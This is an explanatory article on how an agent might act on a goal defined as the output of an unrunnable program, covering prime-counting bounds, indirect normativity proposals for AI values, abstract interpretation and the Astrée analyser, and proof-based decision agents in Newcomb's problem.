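# Acting on a goal defined as the output of a program that is never run

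## Goals defined by a program that nobody runs

An agent, whether a person, a firm or an AI system, can have the unusual goal of maximizing the number that a certain computer program would return. Call the program the goal program, and call the number it would return at the end of a full run its output. If nobody, including the agent, will ever run the program, the agent has an exactly stated goal but no way to look up how well any action serves it. This problem arises mostly in research on advanced AI, where several people have proposed defining a machine's values as the result of a very long process of human reflection, written as a program far too large to run. It is also related to decision theory, which studies rational choice, and static analysis, the branch of computer science that derives facts about what a program can do from its text, without running it.

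### The primes below 10^100

Suppose that an agent's pay depends on N, the number of primes below 10^100. A goal program for N takes a few lines. It tests each whole number below 10^100 for divisors and adds one to a counter whenever it finds a prime. No computer will ever finish running it. In 2022 David Baugh and Kim Walisch announced the exact number of primes below 10^29, and 10^100 is 10^71 times as large as 10^29.

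Mathematicians nevertheless know a good deal about N. Write π(x) for the number of primes up to x, and ln for the natural logarithm. Rosser and Schoenfeld (1962), in *Approximate formulas for some functions of prime numbers*, proved that for every x from 17 upwards

x / ln x < π(x) < 1.25506 · x / ln x.

The logarithm of 10^100 is about 230.26, so N lies between about 4.34×10^97 and 5.45×10^97.

The 1962 bounds on N are enough for some decisions. Suppose an agent can choose between a fixed sum and a contract that pays N/10^97 pounds. If the fixed sum is 4 pounds, the agent should sign the contract, because it pays at least 4.34. If the sum is 6 pounds, the agent should take the money, because the contract pays at most 5.45. If the sum is 5 pounds, the bounds don't determine which option pays more.

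A sharper theorem does. In 1976 Schoenfeld showed that if the Riemann hypothesis holds (a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that governs how the primes spread out), then for x from 2657 upwards

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / 8π,

where li(x), the logarithmic integral, is a smooth function that a computer can evaluate in an instant, and the π on the right is the ordinary circle constant. Johnston (2021), in *Improving bounds on prime counting functions by partial verification*, established the inequality without the hypothesis, but only up to about 1.1×10^26. At 10^100 it stayed conditional until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis: 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement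 and the proof. The inequality now holds outright. At 10^100 it allows an error of at most about 9.2×10^50, which is an enormous number and still tiny beside N. It fixes roughly the first 46 of N's 98 digits. N is about 4.362×10^97, the contract pays about 4.36 pounds, and the agent should take the 5.

People reached this result by deriving more facts about N, without counting any more primes. N was the same number in 1962 as in 2026, and the right choice was also the same.

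If the contract instead pays 10 pounds when N is even and nothing when N is odd, the first 46 digits are of no use, since parity depends on the last digit. *Deterministic methods to find primes* (Polymath, 2010) gives a method for finding the parity of the number of primes in an interval between x and 2x in about x^(1/2−c) steps, for some small positive constant c. This is faster than counting the primes, but when x is near 10^100, its square root is near 10^50. Even if the constant c saved a factor of a million, a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about three billion billion years. So the agent can know the first 46 digits of N and still have no idea whether to prefer this contract or one that pays when N is odd.

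### Definition and value

"The number of primes below 10^100" is a simple, unambiguous definition of a particular 98-digit number, yet about half of that number's digits are unknown. Goal programs rely on the fact that a definition can be easier to write down than to work out. The essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses a similar example, the primes below 2^(2^100), to explain how somebody could define a machine's values precisely without being able to compute them.

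An agent's behaviour can depend on whether its goal is defined by N itself or by its best guess at N. An agent might have settled in 1962 on a guess of, say, 4.9×10^97 and maximised its pay on that assumption ever since. If the guess has become its goal, Alpöge's proof is irrelevant to it. An agent that has kept the definition as its goal will treat the proof as information about what its goal has always been, and will turn down a contract that it used to want.

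The distinction also applies to ethics. Extrapolated volition is a theory on which "right" refers to what a person would conclude after learning more and thinking longer. LessWrong's page on the theory identifies rightness for a given person at a given moment with a fixed logical constant, the result of running that extrapolation on them. Nobody can run it, so everybody remains uncertain about the constant. Someone who imagines taking a pill that makes them want to kill people should not conclude that killing would then be right, because the pill would change what they want but not the result of a calculation that starts from the person they are now.

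Some goal programs take a description of an action as input and would return a score for it. An agent that could run such a program would score every action and pick the best. Other goal programs are parameterless, meaning they take no input and return one number. The prime counter is parameterless, so the agent's choice affects the payment only through the contract, which combines that choice with N. Without the contract, an agent whose goal was to make N as large as possible would have nothing to do, because no action changes how many primes there are.

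A program that takes no input can serve as a goal only if its output somehow depends on what the agent does. For example, the program might contain a model of the world that includes the agent, and return a high number if things in that world go well. The agent would then ask what number the program would return if the agent took one action or another. Researchers disagree about whether this question makes sense, because the program's output is a fixed mathematical fact.

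### Christiano's specification

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the name indirect normativity for a family of proposals for giving an AI system its values. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying the values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions, instead of stating them directly. For a long time, these idealised conditions had no formal definition. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012) defined them in a way that a mathematician could in principle evaluate. He builds the goal in four steps.

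1. Write down a mathematical model of one human brain, complete enough that its response to any experience is a matter of calculation.
2. Specify a hypothetical environment for the modelled person, with access to immense computing power. The environment exists only inside the definition, so its computers can be as large as the author likes.
3. Let the modelled person reflect there, for centuries of subjective time, on what is good.
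4. Take whatever the person finally returns as the utility, the quantity that the real AI system is to maximise.

The whole construction is a program that takes no parameters and outputs a number, so the person inside only has to return a number. Commenters pointed this out when the post appeared, but retellings usually say that the person returns a utility function in the ordinary sense, a rule that assigns a number to every state of the world. The person can produce the number without putting a theory of value into words, by designing another computation, perhaps one that models the outside world and grades it, and returning its result.

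Christiano took this indirect approach because moral philosophy is slow and he thought humanity faced a threat of catastrophe in the meantime. He thought it made sense to work on avoiding the catastrophe and leave the philosophy to someone with more time, even if that person existed only in a definition.

Christiano did not consider his proposal an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, and he told readers that they would not want to run an AI on these values. To his knowledge, though, it was the first precise specification of a goal that was "not terrible", meaning that it did not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without caveats or restrictions. He saw merit in the proposal because it gave critics something exact to object to.

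*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* lists choices that the recipe leaves open: whose brain to model, at what age, in what surroundings, and how long to let the model think. Hungry people reason badly and give less, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but a mind that cannot go hungry may care less about people who do. Each choice yields a different goal program and perhaps a very different output, so the essay concludes that the recipe hides ethical questions among technical ones. This is a serious objection to the claim that the output deserves to be maximised, but the goal can still be precise, because once somebody has made the choices, the output is as definite as N. The problem of how an agent could act on such a goal also remains, and it would be equally hard if everyone agreed that the chosen brain was the right one.

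### An older program and a newer one

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is a well-known predecessor of Christiano's construction. It proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want under better conditions, described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and if we had grown closer to the people we would like to be. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B, so his decision is for A but his volition is for B. The program that extrapolates volition, which Yudkowsky calls the dynamic, takes as input a readout or an approximate model of people's brains, together with whatever else the AI knows. It returns an account of what those people would want and a measure of how unreliable that account is. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for the degree to which the extrapolation is unpredictable, "muddle" for the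 degree to which it contradicts itself, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today. When spread and muddle grow too large, the young AI should not guess. It should leave the matter pending and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way. Preventing something also requires less agreement among the extrapolated people than bringing something about. The proposal thus includes a policy for when the AI cannot determine the program's output, although Yudkowsky describes the dynamic itself only as "something complicated".

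Leake and Persson (2023), working at the research group Orthogonal, later filled in that blank with several pages of formulas that formalise the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. The program begins with a real file on some computer and searches a mathematical model of all computable universes for ours and for that file within it. The search gives more weight to simple and fast ways of reading the file out of the physics. The program then replaces the file with a different text of the same length, a question such as a request for a good scoring of actions, and computes how history would have continued from there. It searches that altered future for an answer, identified by a cryptographic signature computed from the question and the answer together. The interval is the stretch of history between the two. Finally, the program reads the answer as a piece of mathematics and evaluates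 it. It returns a function from actions to numbers between 0 and 1, combined over all the hypotheses the search has found about which universe and which file are the right ones. So QACI, unlike Christiano's program, yields something that takes an action as input. Leake and Persson considered having it return a utility function over worlds but decided against it, partly because they saw no sign that this would make the AI's guessing easier.

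They speak of guessing. In their formalism, the AI is a program that receives the definition of the scoring function, but never the scores, and picks an action that it expects to score well, "within its limited capabilities".

### Reasoning in place of running

All of this rests on the claim that an AI can follow an instruction to do what program X would output by reasoning about what X would be likely to output, without running X. The claim came up in the 2012 discussion of Christiano's post, where one critic found the idea baroque. He said it handed the problem over to nonexistent simulated people on nonexistent hardware, and could appeal only to somebody with colossal computers and no time left. The reply was that the plan needs no colossal computers, because one can write the goal directly into an AI that starts out on weak hardware.

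The primes show that the claim is sometimes true. Two theorems and a minute's arithmetic settle the choice between the contract and 5 pounds, though the program behind the contract will never finish. It is much less clear how far this carries over to a program that contains a person. The bounds on N come from more than two centuries of work on one very regular object, and no theorem limits what a given human being will conclude after three hundred years of thought. A commenter in the discussion voiced a different kind of hope. People can read Christiano's definition and form some sensible expectations about it, for instance that the modelled person would not end up in favour of killing everyone. An AI as clever as those people should be able to do the same, and it could learn more about the modelled person by watching real people or asking them questions. On this view, the AI only has to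 understand roughly what is going on in its goal program. The commenter added that this assumes a lot, since the process has to work, and for the reasons its designers believe it does.

One reason not to run the program is that it may need more computing power than any computer that anyone could build. Another is that, for some programs, no general method can determine whether a run would ever end. A goal program that models people in enough detail may also create beings whose suffering would matter morally.

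An agent that cannot run its goal program has what philosophers and computer scientists call logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not worked out. Uncertainty about tomorrow's weather is different, because it comes from a lack of information about the world. The agent with the parity contract has all the information it needs, since what a prime is and what 10^100 is together settle whether N is even. Logical uncertainty is the last of three reasons that Yudkowsky gave, in his account of spread, why a person's chance of wanting a banana tomorrow may be 30 per cent: quantum randomness, facts that nobody has yet learned, or an intractable calculation.

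Textbook probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. It requires an agent to give probability 1 to any statement that follows from what the agent is certain of. Arithmetic implies either that N is even or that N is odd, so an agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must give "N is even" a probability of exactly 1 or exactly 0. The rule doesn't help the agent find out which. A sensible person offered the parity contract would give "N is even" a probability of one half and value the contract at 5 pounds. That person is incoherent by the textbook definition, and anyone who defends the answer has to say which rules of probability to relax or drop.

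There are four main answers to how an agent in this position can choose. It can search for proofs that a given action leads to a given output, and take the action with the best output it can prove. It can assign probabilities to the possible outputs, despite the difficulty just described, and act on the expected value. It can use only guaranteed bounds and choose the action whose worst possible result is best, as the 1962 inequality justified signing the contract when the alternative was 4 pounds. Or its designers can decide that the form of the goal is the problem and stop defining value by a program.

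## How static analysis bounds an output without running the program

An agent that acts on proofs, probabilities or guaranteed bounds must start from some facts about the output. For the prime counter, number theorists worked them out by hand. Static analysis derives such facts mechanically from a program's text. Engineers use it mostly to look for errors in software, but the same methods that bound a variable in a flight computer can bound the output of a goal program.

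### Why exact answers are out of reach

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can always determine correctly whether any given program would eventually stop, a question known as the halting problem. Suppose such a program, H, existed. It could then be built into a second program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would halt with its own text as input. D loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of H's answer about D. H is wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

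Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem establishes that no method can correctly answer a nontrivial question about what a program does, as opposed to how its text reads, for every program. A question is trivial if it has the same answer for all programs. For example, no checker can always tell whether a program returns a number above 50. If one could, it could be applied to a new program that runs any chosen program P and then returns 60. The new program returns a number above 50 if P halts, and returns nothing if P runs forever. The checker's answer would therefore settle whether P halts, and Turing had proved that no method can do this for every P.

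The two theorems rule out a general tool that reads any goal program and reports its exact output. They do not rule out an exact answer for a particular program, as the bounds on the number of primes show. Many goal programs certainly halt, because they make a fixed number of passes through a loop, and a full run of one of these would give its exact output. But the run can take too long to be practical. A program that makes 10^30 passes would take about 32,000 years on a machine that does 10^18 passes a second.

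A tool can still give answers that are never wrong if it is allowed to answer "don't know". For example, it could run a program for up to a million steps, then report "halts" if the program has stopped and "don't know" if it hasn't. Similarly, an analyser can report "the output never exceeds 100" when it has established this and "don't know" otherwise. The overview *Abstract Interpretation* explains that tools are easy to design if they may be wrong or may never finish, but much harder if they must always finish and never be wrong.

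In *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, Cousot contrasts two ways to approximate what a program can do. Testing examines some of the program's possible runs, which gives an under-approximation. Everything it includes can really happen, but it may leave out other behavior, including errors. A sound analysis gives an over-approximation because it covers every possible run and perhaps some impossible ones. It may warn of errors that never occur, but it never misses a real error of the kind it looks for.

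### Sets of values in place of values

Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot published abstract interpretation, a general theory of sound over-approximation, in 1977. An analyser based on it works through the program's steps as a computer would, but on descriptions of sets of values instead of the values themselves.

A concrete state gives the value of every variable at one moment. Take a program with a single variable v, so that a set of concrete states is just a set of numbers, such as {60, 63, 100}. An abstract domain is a collection of simpler descriptions that a computer can store and manipulate. The simplest useful one is the interval domain, whose members are ranges [a, b], where a and b may be infinite. Two maps connect the sets with the intervals. The abstraction map α takes a set to the smallest interval that contains it, so α({60, 63, 100}) = [60, 100]. The concretisation map γ takes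 an interval to the set of all numbers in it. If v is a whole number, γ([60, 100]) has 41 members. Going from the set to the interval and back has added 38 numbers and lost none. In general, for any set S and interval I,

α(S) lies within I exactly when S ⊆ γ(I).

Mathematicians call a pair of maps with this property a Galois connection.

Each step f of the program, such as "add 1 to v", needs an abstract counterpart f# that works on intervals. The soundness condition is that for every interval I,

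f(γ(I)) ⊆ γ(f#(I)).

If v was in the interval I before the step, it is in f#(I) afterwards. For adding 1, f# takes [a, b] to [a + 1, b + 1]. When the analyser can't determine the result of a test, it works through both branches and takes the join of the results, written ⊔, which is the smallest interval that covers both.

An interval analysis can lose a good deal of precision when it combines steps, even if each step is exact on its own. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of X − 0.2·X, where X lies between 0 and 1. The expression equals 0.8·X, so the result lies between 0 and 0.8. An analysis that takes one operation at a time first finds that 0.2·X lies in [0, 0.2], then subtracts that interval from [0, 1] as if the two X's were unrelated, and gets [−0.2, 1]. This range is sound but wider than necessary, and simplifying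 the expression first avoids the problem.

Loops need one more idea. Let S be the set of starting values and f the body of the loop. The set of all values that v can have at the top of the loop, after any number of passes, is the smallest set X such that

X = S ∪ f(X).

Such a set is a fixpoint, because applying the right-hand side to it gives it back unchanged. Finding the smallest fixpoint may take as long as running the program, but an interval I is a valid bound if it contains the starting values and f#(I) lies within I. Then v starts inside I and every pass keeps it there, whether the program makes one pass or 10^30. Because this argument doesn't depend on the number of passes, an analysis can finish in a moment even when the program would run for 32,000 years.

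### Three actions and their loops

Suppose that an agent can take one of three actions, A, B or C, and that its goal program takes the action as input and returns a score for it. The program sets v to a starting score, makes 10^30 passes through a loop and returns v. On each pass, a test selects one of two branches:

- For A, v starts at 50, and both branches leave it alone.
- For B, v starts at 60. One branch adds 1 and clamps the result to the range 0–100, and the other does nothing.
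- For C, v starts at 80. One branch adds 1 and the other subtracts 1, and both clamp the result to 0–100.

Clamping replaces any number above 100 with 100 and any number below 0 with 0. The test may be an enormous calculation, such as a day in the life of a simulated person that ends in approval or disapproval. The analysis skips this calculation and allows for both outcomes on every pass, which is sound as long as it allows for everything the skipped calculation could do. In *Astrée*, the Airbus engineers Delmas and Souyris describe checking flight software with an analyser that treats the sine function this way, using only the fact that a sine lies between −1 and 1.

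For A, the analysis starts with [50, 50]. The loop body maps [50, 50] to itself, so the analysis stops, and the output is exactly 50.

For B, one round of analysis takes an interval I to

[60, 60] ⊔ clamp(I + 1) ⊔ I,

where the last term comes from the branch that does nothing. Starting from [60, 60], the rounds give [60, 61], then [60, 62], and so on up to [60, 100], which the 40th round reaches and the 41st confirms. For C, a round takes I to

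[80, 80] ⊔ clamp(I + 1) ⊔ clamp(I − 1),

and the intervals are [79, 81], [78, 82] and so on, until the 80th round reaches [0, 100].

Repeating rounds works here only because the clamp is near. If the clamp on B were at 10^29, the analysis would need about 10^29 rounds, and without a clamp it would never finish. Analysers therefore use widening, a deliberate jump to a looser bound. In its simplest form, it compares the new interval with the old one and sets any bound that has moved outwards to −∞ or +∞. For B, the first round moves the upper bound from 60 to 61, so the interval becomes [60, +∞). Another round changes nothing, and the analysis stops. For C, both bounds move in the first round, and the result is (−∞, +∞).

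After widening, the analyser can recover some of the lost precision by narrowing, which means applying another round to the loose interval and keeping any tighter bound. This is safe because if an interval contains every value v can have at the top of the loop, so does the interval produced by another round. For C, narrowing recovers all of the lost precision, because both branches clamp and so turn even (−∞, +∞) into [0, 100]. Narrowing doesn't help with B. The branch that adds 1 brings the upper bound back to 100, but the branch that does nothing returns [60, +∞) unchanged, so the join of the two is still [60, +∞).

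Widening in smaller steps gives a tighter bound for B. Blanchet and colleagues' analyser uses a finite list of thresholds that includes −∞ and +∞. When an upper bound grows, widening moves it to the smallest threshold at least as large as the new bound. When a lower bound falls, widening moves it to the largest threshold no larger than the new bound. With 0 and 100 on the list, B's upper bound goes from 61 to 100, the next round confirms [60, 100], and the analysis ends. C goes directly to [0, 100].

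| Action | Start | After one round | Plain widening | Then narrowing | Widening with thresholds 0 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | [50, 50] | [50, 50] | [50, 50] | [50, 50] | [50, 50] |
| B | [60, 60] | [60, 61] | [60, +∞) | [60, +∞) | [60, 100] |
| C | [80, 80] | [79, 81] | (−∞, +∞) | [0, 100] | [0, 100] |

The thresholds 0 and 100 are easy to choose because both numbers appear in the program. Mauborgne, one of the analyser's developers, says in the lecture *ASTRÉE* that later versions collect thresholds for each variable from the tests and assignments that involve it. In 2003 the thresholds formed a geometric progression. If they were the powers of two, B's upper bound would go to 64, then to 128, and stay there, since the do-nothing branch would preserve 128 just as it preserved infinity.

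A threshold that is higher than necessary does less harm when the loop moves values towards a limit. Suppose that X starts at 5 and each pass replaces it with 0.9·X + 35. X never exceeds 35/(1 − 0.9) = 350, so any threshold of 350 or more stops the bound from growing. If the thresholds are powers of two, the bound settles at 512. Narrowing can then lower it to 495.8, and repeating the step brings it closer to 350.

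Widening leaves B's guaranteed minimum at 60, and a cautious agent would look at that figure. But an agent attracted by high upper bounds would favor B because of an infinite upper bound that is only a by-product of the analysis.

### False positives and the price of precision

If an analyser with plain widening checked whether any score can exceed 100, it would warn about B. This would be a false positive, because the clamp makes such a score impossible. Adding thresholds to the widening removes the warning.

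The interval [60, 100] is still not an exact answer. The test in the loop is a definite calculation, so B has a single output, and at least 40 of the 41 whole numbers in the interval can't be that output. If the test could come out either way on every pass, B could end on any of the 41 numbers, so no domain could give a tighter bound unless the analysis also examined how the test is calculated.

In other programs, the imprecision comes from the domain. Zheng and Yao (2026), in *Analyzing the Analyzers*, consider two variables x and y that are at least 0 and add up to at most 10. Intervals bound each variable separately, from 0 to 10, which allows 121 pairs of whole numbers, although only 66 satisfy the condition. The octagon domain also bounds sums and differences of two variables, so it can represent x + y ≤ 10 and exclude the other 55 pairs. Polyhedra can represent any linear inequality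 among any number of variables.

This extra precision takes more computing time. Blanchet and colleagues explain that the running time of an octagon analysis grows with the cube of the number of variables, and that of a polyhedron analysis grows exponentially. They had more than 10,000 variables, so they used thousands of small octagons instead of one large one. In a program of 75,000 lines, the analyser selected 2,600 groups averaging four variables each, but only 400 of the groups improved the result. Keeping only those 400 cut the analysis time on their largest example from 1 hour 40 minutes to 40 minutes.

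Zheng and Yao measured how much precision the extra computation adds. They took 2,006 logical formulas that two existing program analysers had produced, computed the best description of each formula in each domain, and counted how many of the states it allowed were real. Intervals averaged 76.1 per cent and octagons 77.2, while the median time rose from 0.48 to 4.65 seconds. A domain that takes little computation, and records only which binary digits of a variable must be 0 or 1, did better than both, at 85.7 per cent. It can also show that a score that starts at 60 and only changes by 2 stays even, because the last binary digit is always 0. Intervals can't show this, since any interval of several whole numbers includes an odd one. The comparison leaves out another 1,094 formulas because counting took too long.

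Although octagons have only a small average advantage, a single relation between variables may determine whether a particular warning goes away. In one of Delmas and Souyris's cases, a program reads a table at a position given by the sum of two numbers. The first lies between 0 and 1,117 and the second between 0 and 341, so an interval analysis allows positions up to 1,458, well past position 1,118, where the meaningful entries end. In fact, large values of the first number occur only with small values of the second. Octagons can express a limit on the sum, but the analyser had already merged 52 different cases and lost this connection. Delmas and Souyris made it treat the cases separately and got the right limit, but the warning remained until the analyser's developers improved how the octagon and interval domains exchanged information.

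Splitting into cases can also succeed where narrowing fails. *The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation* (2026) works through a loop in which y always equals −x and z is −x·y. Since z equals x², it can't be negative. The octagon domain records that x + y = 0, but the analysis can't use this in a multiplication, so it combines x = −4 with y = −3 and computes a lower bound of −12 for z. Narrowing repeats the same multiplication and gets −12 again. Splitting the loop's states at x = 0 allows the analysis to find that z is at least 0 on either side, and it keeps that bound.

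### Astrée and the Airbus code

The best evidence that a sound analysis can be precise on large, real programs comes from Astrée, an analyser that Blanchet, Cousot and their colleagues began building at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris in November 2001. Astrée looks for run-time errors in C programs, such as dividing by zero, reading beyond the end of an array, or computing a number too large for the computer to represent. Its first big target was the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, which has 132,000 lines.

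The team's earlier analyser raised 1,200 false alarms on the main program of this family. By June 2003 Blanchet and colleagues had reduced this to 11, and to 3 on some versions. In November 2003, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, Astrée proved the A340 program free of run-time errors, with no false alarms, in 1 hour 20 minutes on an ordinary PC. Cousot (2007), in *Avionic Software Verification by Abstract Interpretation*, gives a time of 40 minutes and reports that a commercial analyser took three and a half days to analyse the same program and raised 4,200 alarms.

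The larger A380 program came next. Cousot dates its first analysis without alarms to November 2004, and by 2007 he reports a program of a million lines and an analysis that takes 34 hours. Mauborgne reports 700,000 lines, a 6-hour analysis and no false alarms, perhaps for a different version of the program.

Even a low rate of false alarms is too high for this kind of work, because somebody has to investigate every alarm. According to the École Normale Supérieure page, general-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10 to 20 per cent of a program's basic operations, and even 1 per cent would mean 1,000 alarms in a program with 100,000 operations. After raising an alarm about an error that would wreck the rest of the run, Astrée continues its analysis as if the error had not happened. For example, if a program uses a number between 0 and 10 to pick an entry from a table of four,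 Astrée warns about it and from then on assumes the number is between 0 and 3. Every bound it derives after an unresolved alarm therefore depends on the alarm being false.

The team reached zero alarms by fitting Astrée to one family of programs. These programs read sensors, compute, send commands, wait for the next clock tick and start again, and they avoid features of C that are hard to analyse, such as recursion. Blanchet and colleagues began with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm was false. They traced each alarm back to where the analysis had lost precision, fixed the cause and ran the analyser again. Sometimes a widening or an abstract operation was too coarse, and sometimes they had to invent a new domain because no existing one could express the fact that the proof needed. A single fix often removed dozens or hundreds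 of alarms, because an imprecise bound on one value also makes the analysis of values computed from it imprecise.

Counters of external events caused many of the early alarms. These counters go up by at most 1 per clock tick, and the system can run for only a limited time without a restart, so their values are bounded. A plain interval analysis misses this bound because it doesn't relate the counters to the clock. The team added a domain that relates each variable to the clock. In a goal program, the number of passes could serve as the clock. If B had no clamp, such a domain would bound its score by 60 + 10^30, while plain widening would give infinity.

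Digital filters, which smooth a signal, needed a new shape. A filter of the kind in these programs computes a new value aX − bY + t from the latest value X, the one before it, Y, and a new input t. Its values stay bounded, but no interval or octagon is stable under this step. An ellipse is. Blanchet and colleagues proved that if 0 < b < 1, a² < 4b and t never exceeds M in size, then the constraint

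X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k

survives every step, provided that k is at least (M/(1 − √b))². Astrée finds suitable values of k by itself, allows for the rounding errors of computer arithmetic, and reads off bounds on X from the ellipse.

Airbus's engineers could do the last part of fitting the analyser to a program themselves. Delmas and Souyris applied Astrée to another control program, of about 200,000 lines, and each analysis took about 6 hours. The first raised 467 alarms, many of which came from one small routine that left the computed range of a variable 200 times as wide as before. Astrée was widening too often there, and when its developers added an option to widen half as often, 327 alarms remained. A second routine interpolated between neighbouring entries of a table and divided by their difference. The entries always differed, but Astrée had merged all the positions in the table and so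 allowed a difference of 0. Delmas and Souyris had it analyse each position separately, which left 11 alarms, and they eventually eliminated those too.

At least one of those 11 alarms was real. The program checked two hardware registers, then read them again to divide by their sum. A register can change between readings, so the program could have divided by zero. Good fitting removed false alarms but kept this warning.

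This precision depends on the family of programs being analysed. Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program may make the analyser too imprecise again, so the analyser's makers must be ready to adapt it. AstréeA is a version for flight software in which several processes run side by side. After four years of work, it could handle a program of 1.6 million lines, but still "with many alarms", according to *INS*, a page of the French national research agency (ANR).

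A goal program that contains a simulated person would be much harder to analyse. Nobody has an older program of the same family whose correct results they know and could use to tell false alarms from real ones. To rule out an overflow, Astrée only has to show that a number stays within the range the computer can represent, about ±3.4×10^38 for the most common type in these programs, so a bound of a billion is enough. An agent choosing between actions may need much tighter bounds, because it may have to tell a score of 60 from a score of 80.

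### Help from users and language models

Since 2025 several groups have looked for easier ways to provide the help that specialists gave Astrée, such as letting users state what they know. *Static Analysis Under Non-Deterministic Program Assumptions* (2026) describes an analysis that accepts assumptions about particular places in a program and, in a single pass, works out what would follow from any selection of them. A user who noticed the clamp in B could assume that v is at most 100 at the top of the loop and recover the bound that plain widening lost, though the result would be only as reliable as that assumption.

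Another approach is to have a language model write parts of the analyser. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025), a model proposes an abstract counterpart for an operation, and a separate program checks whether it is sound. If it isn't, the checker returns a counterexample and a measure of how far the proposal is from being sound, and the model tries again. For common non-linear operations, the results performed as well as experts' handwritten versions. The model can fail to find a sound counterpart, but any proposal that passes the check is sound regardless of how it was produced.

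In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use language models to help sort real warnings from false ones. In their system, Evident, the language model writes a harness, a small program that sets up the situation in which the suspicious code would run. The sound analyser Frama-C/Eva, not the model, then determines whether the error can occur there. The researchers tested Evident on 200 warnings about Android drivers, the programs that connect the phone's operating system to its hardware. Forty warnings were about confirmed bugs and 160 were false. Depending on which of four models it used, Evident dismissed between 48.8 and 63.8 per cent of the false alarms and none of the 40 bugs.

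When Li and colleagues let the language model make the final decision, it dismissed more false alarms but also some real bugs, whichever model they used. With GPT-5.5, these versions were right slightly more often overall, by 2 to 5.5 percentage points, but dismissed 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs. One bug that both an earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had missed shows how this can happen. The code checks that a 64-bit integer is no greater than 16, cuts it down to 32 bits, and uses the result to limit how far it writes into a table with 16 entries. This looks safe, but −(2^32 − 17) passes the check and becomes 17 when cut down, so the program writes past the end of the table. An interval analysis that starts from all possible 64-bit values includes this case automatically.

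Evident as a whole is not sound in the way Astrée is. Eva's conclusion applies only to the harness, so if the language model has left out an input that matters, the real program may still have the bug. Evident therefore makes the harness start from the full range of the relevant numbers and checks that it exercises the steps named in the original warning, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that these checks don't prove that nothing is missing. Catching all 40 bugs doesn't prove that Evident never misses one, since a method that missed one bug in twenty would still catch all 40 about 13 per cent of the time.

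## Acting on what can be proved about the output

Static analysis can establish that one action scores exactly 50 and another at least 60, but an agent still needs a way to choose an action from such facts. In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov, contributors to the discussion site LessWrong, described an agent that makes this choice using only proofs. Slepnev (2010) set out the algorithm in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* and credited Nesov with the idea behind it. Nesov had built on Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs.

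The setting has two programs. One, agent(), returns a number that stands for an action. The other, world(), calls agent() and returns a number that measures how well things turn out. It plays the part of the goal program, and Slepnev originally named it utility(). Neither program takes input or involves chance, so each has exactly one output. The agent can read the code of both.

The agent works through all proofs up to a fixed length and collects every theorem of the form

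if agent() = a, then world() = u.

When the search ends, agent() picks the theorem with the highest u and performs that theorem's action a. It never runs world(). If it did, world() would call agent(), which would run world() again, and so on forever. The search, by contrast, always ends because it covers only proofs of limited length.

### Newcomb's problem

Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have argued about since Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A reliable predictor sets out two boxes. Box 1 holds $1,000. Box 2 holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only box 2, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The agent then chooses. If action 1 is taking only box 2 and action 2 is taking both, the problem looks like this as a program:

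```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    return box2 if agent() == 1 else box1 + box2
```

The first call to agent() is the prediction, and the second is the choice. Two theorems follow from these lines, whatever the code of agent() is. If agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000, and if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000. The agent therefore takes only box 2 and gets the million.

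Both calls return the same number, so no short proof shows the proof-searching agent taking both boxes and finding the million there. The agent therefore never makes the comparison used by people who would take both boxes, who argue that the money is already in place, so taking both must bring $1,000 more.

One commenter pointed out that an agent facing this program doesn't need proofs, because it could replace agent() with 1, then with 2, and compare the results. Proofs are useful in Nesov's variant, where the predictor is a separate program, agent2(), that returns the same number as agent() but may have very different code. An agent that replaced only the visible call to agent() would leave the prediction unchanged and conclude that taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more. A proof-searching agent can first prove that agent2() = agent() and then derive the same two theorems as before.

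In Nesov's version, even the final choice can appear under another program's name, in which case world() never mentions agent() and the agent has to work out where its decision matters. This is useful if a goal program contains a detailed model of the physical world, because such a model would represent the agent as matter, without labelling it.

### How a fixed output can depend on a decision

An agent could influence a program's output even though that output is a mathematical fact. A payroll program is a simpler example of this kind of dependence. Once its data are fixed, the program has only one possible output, and so does the tax routine inside it. The payroll total still depends on the tax routine, in the sense that the routine's result determines part of the total.

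Like the tax routine, the agent starts with some facts about world() and can deduce others, though usually not the output. The agent can make the statement "agent() = 1" true by returning 1. That statement and the theorem about action 1 together imply that world() = 1,000,000. Nesov explained in the discussion of *What a reduction of “could” could look like* that an agent that proves the theorem and then performs action 1 in effect concludes that the output was a million in the first place. The decision doesn't change the output from one number to another. Nesov called this kind of influence ambient control.

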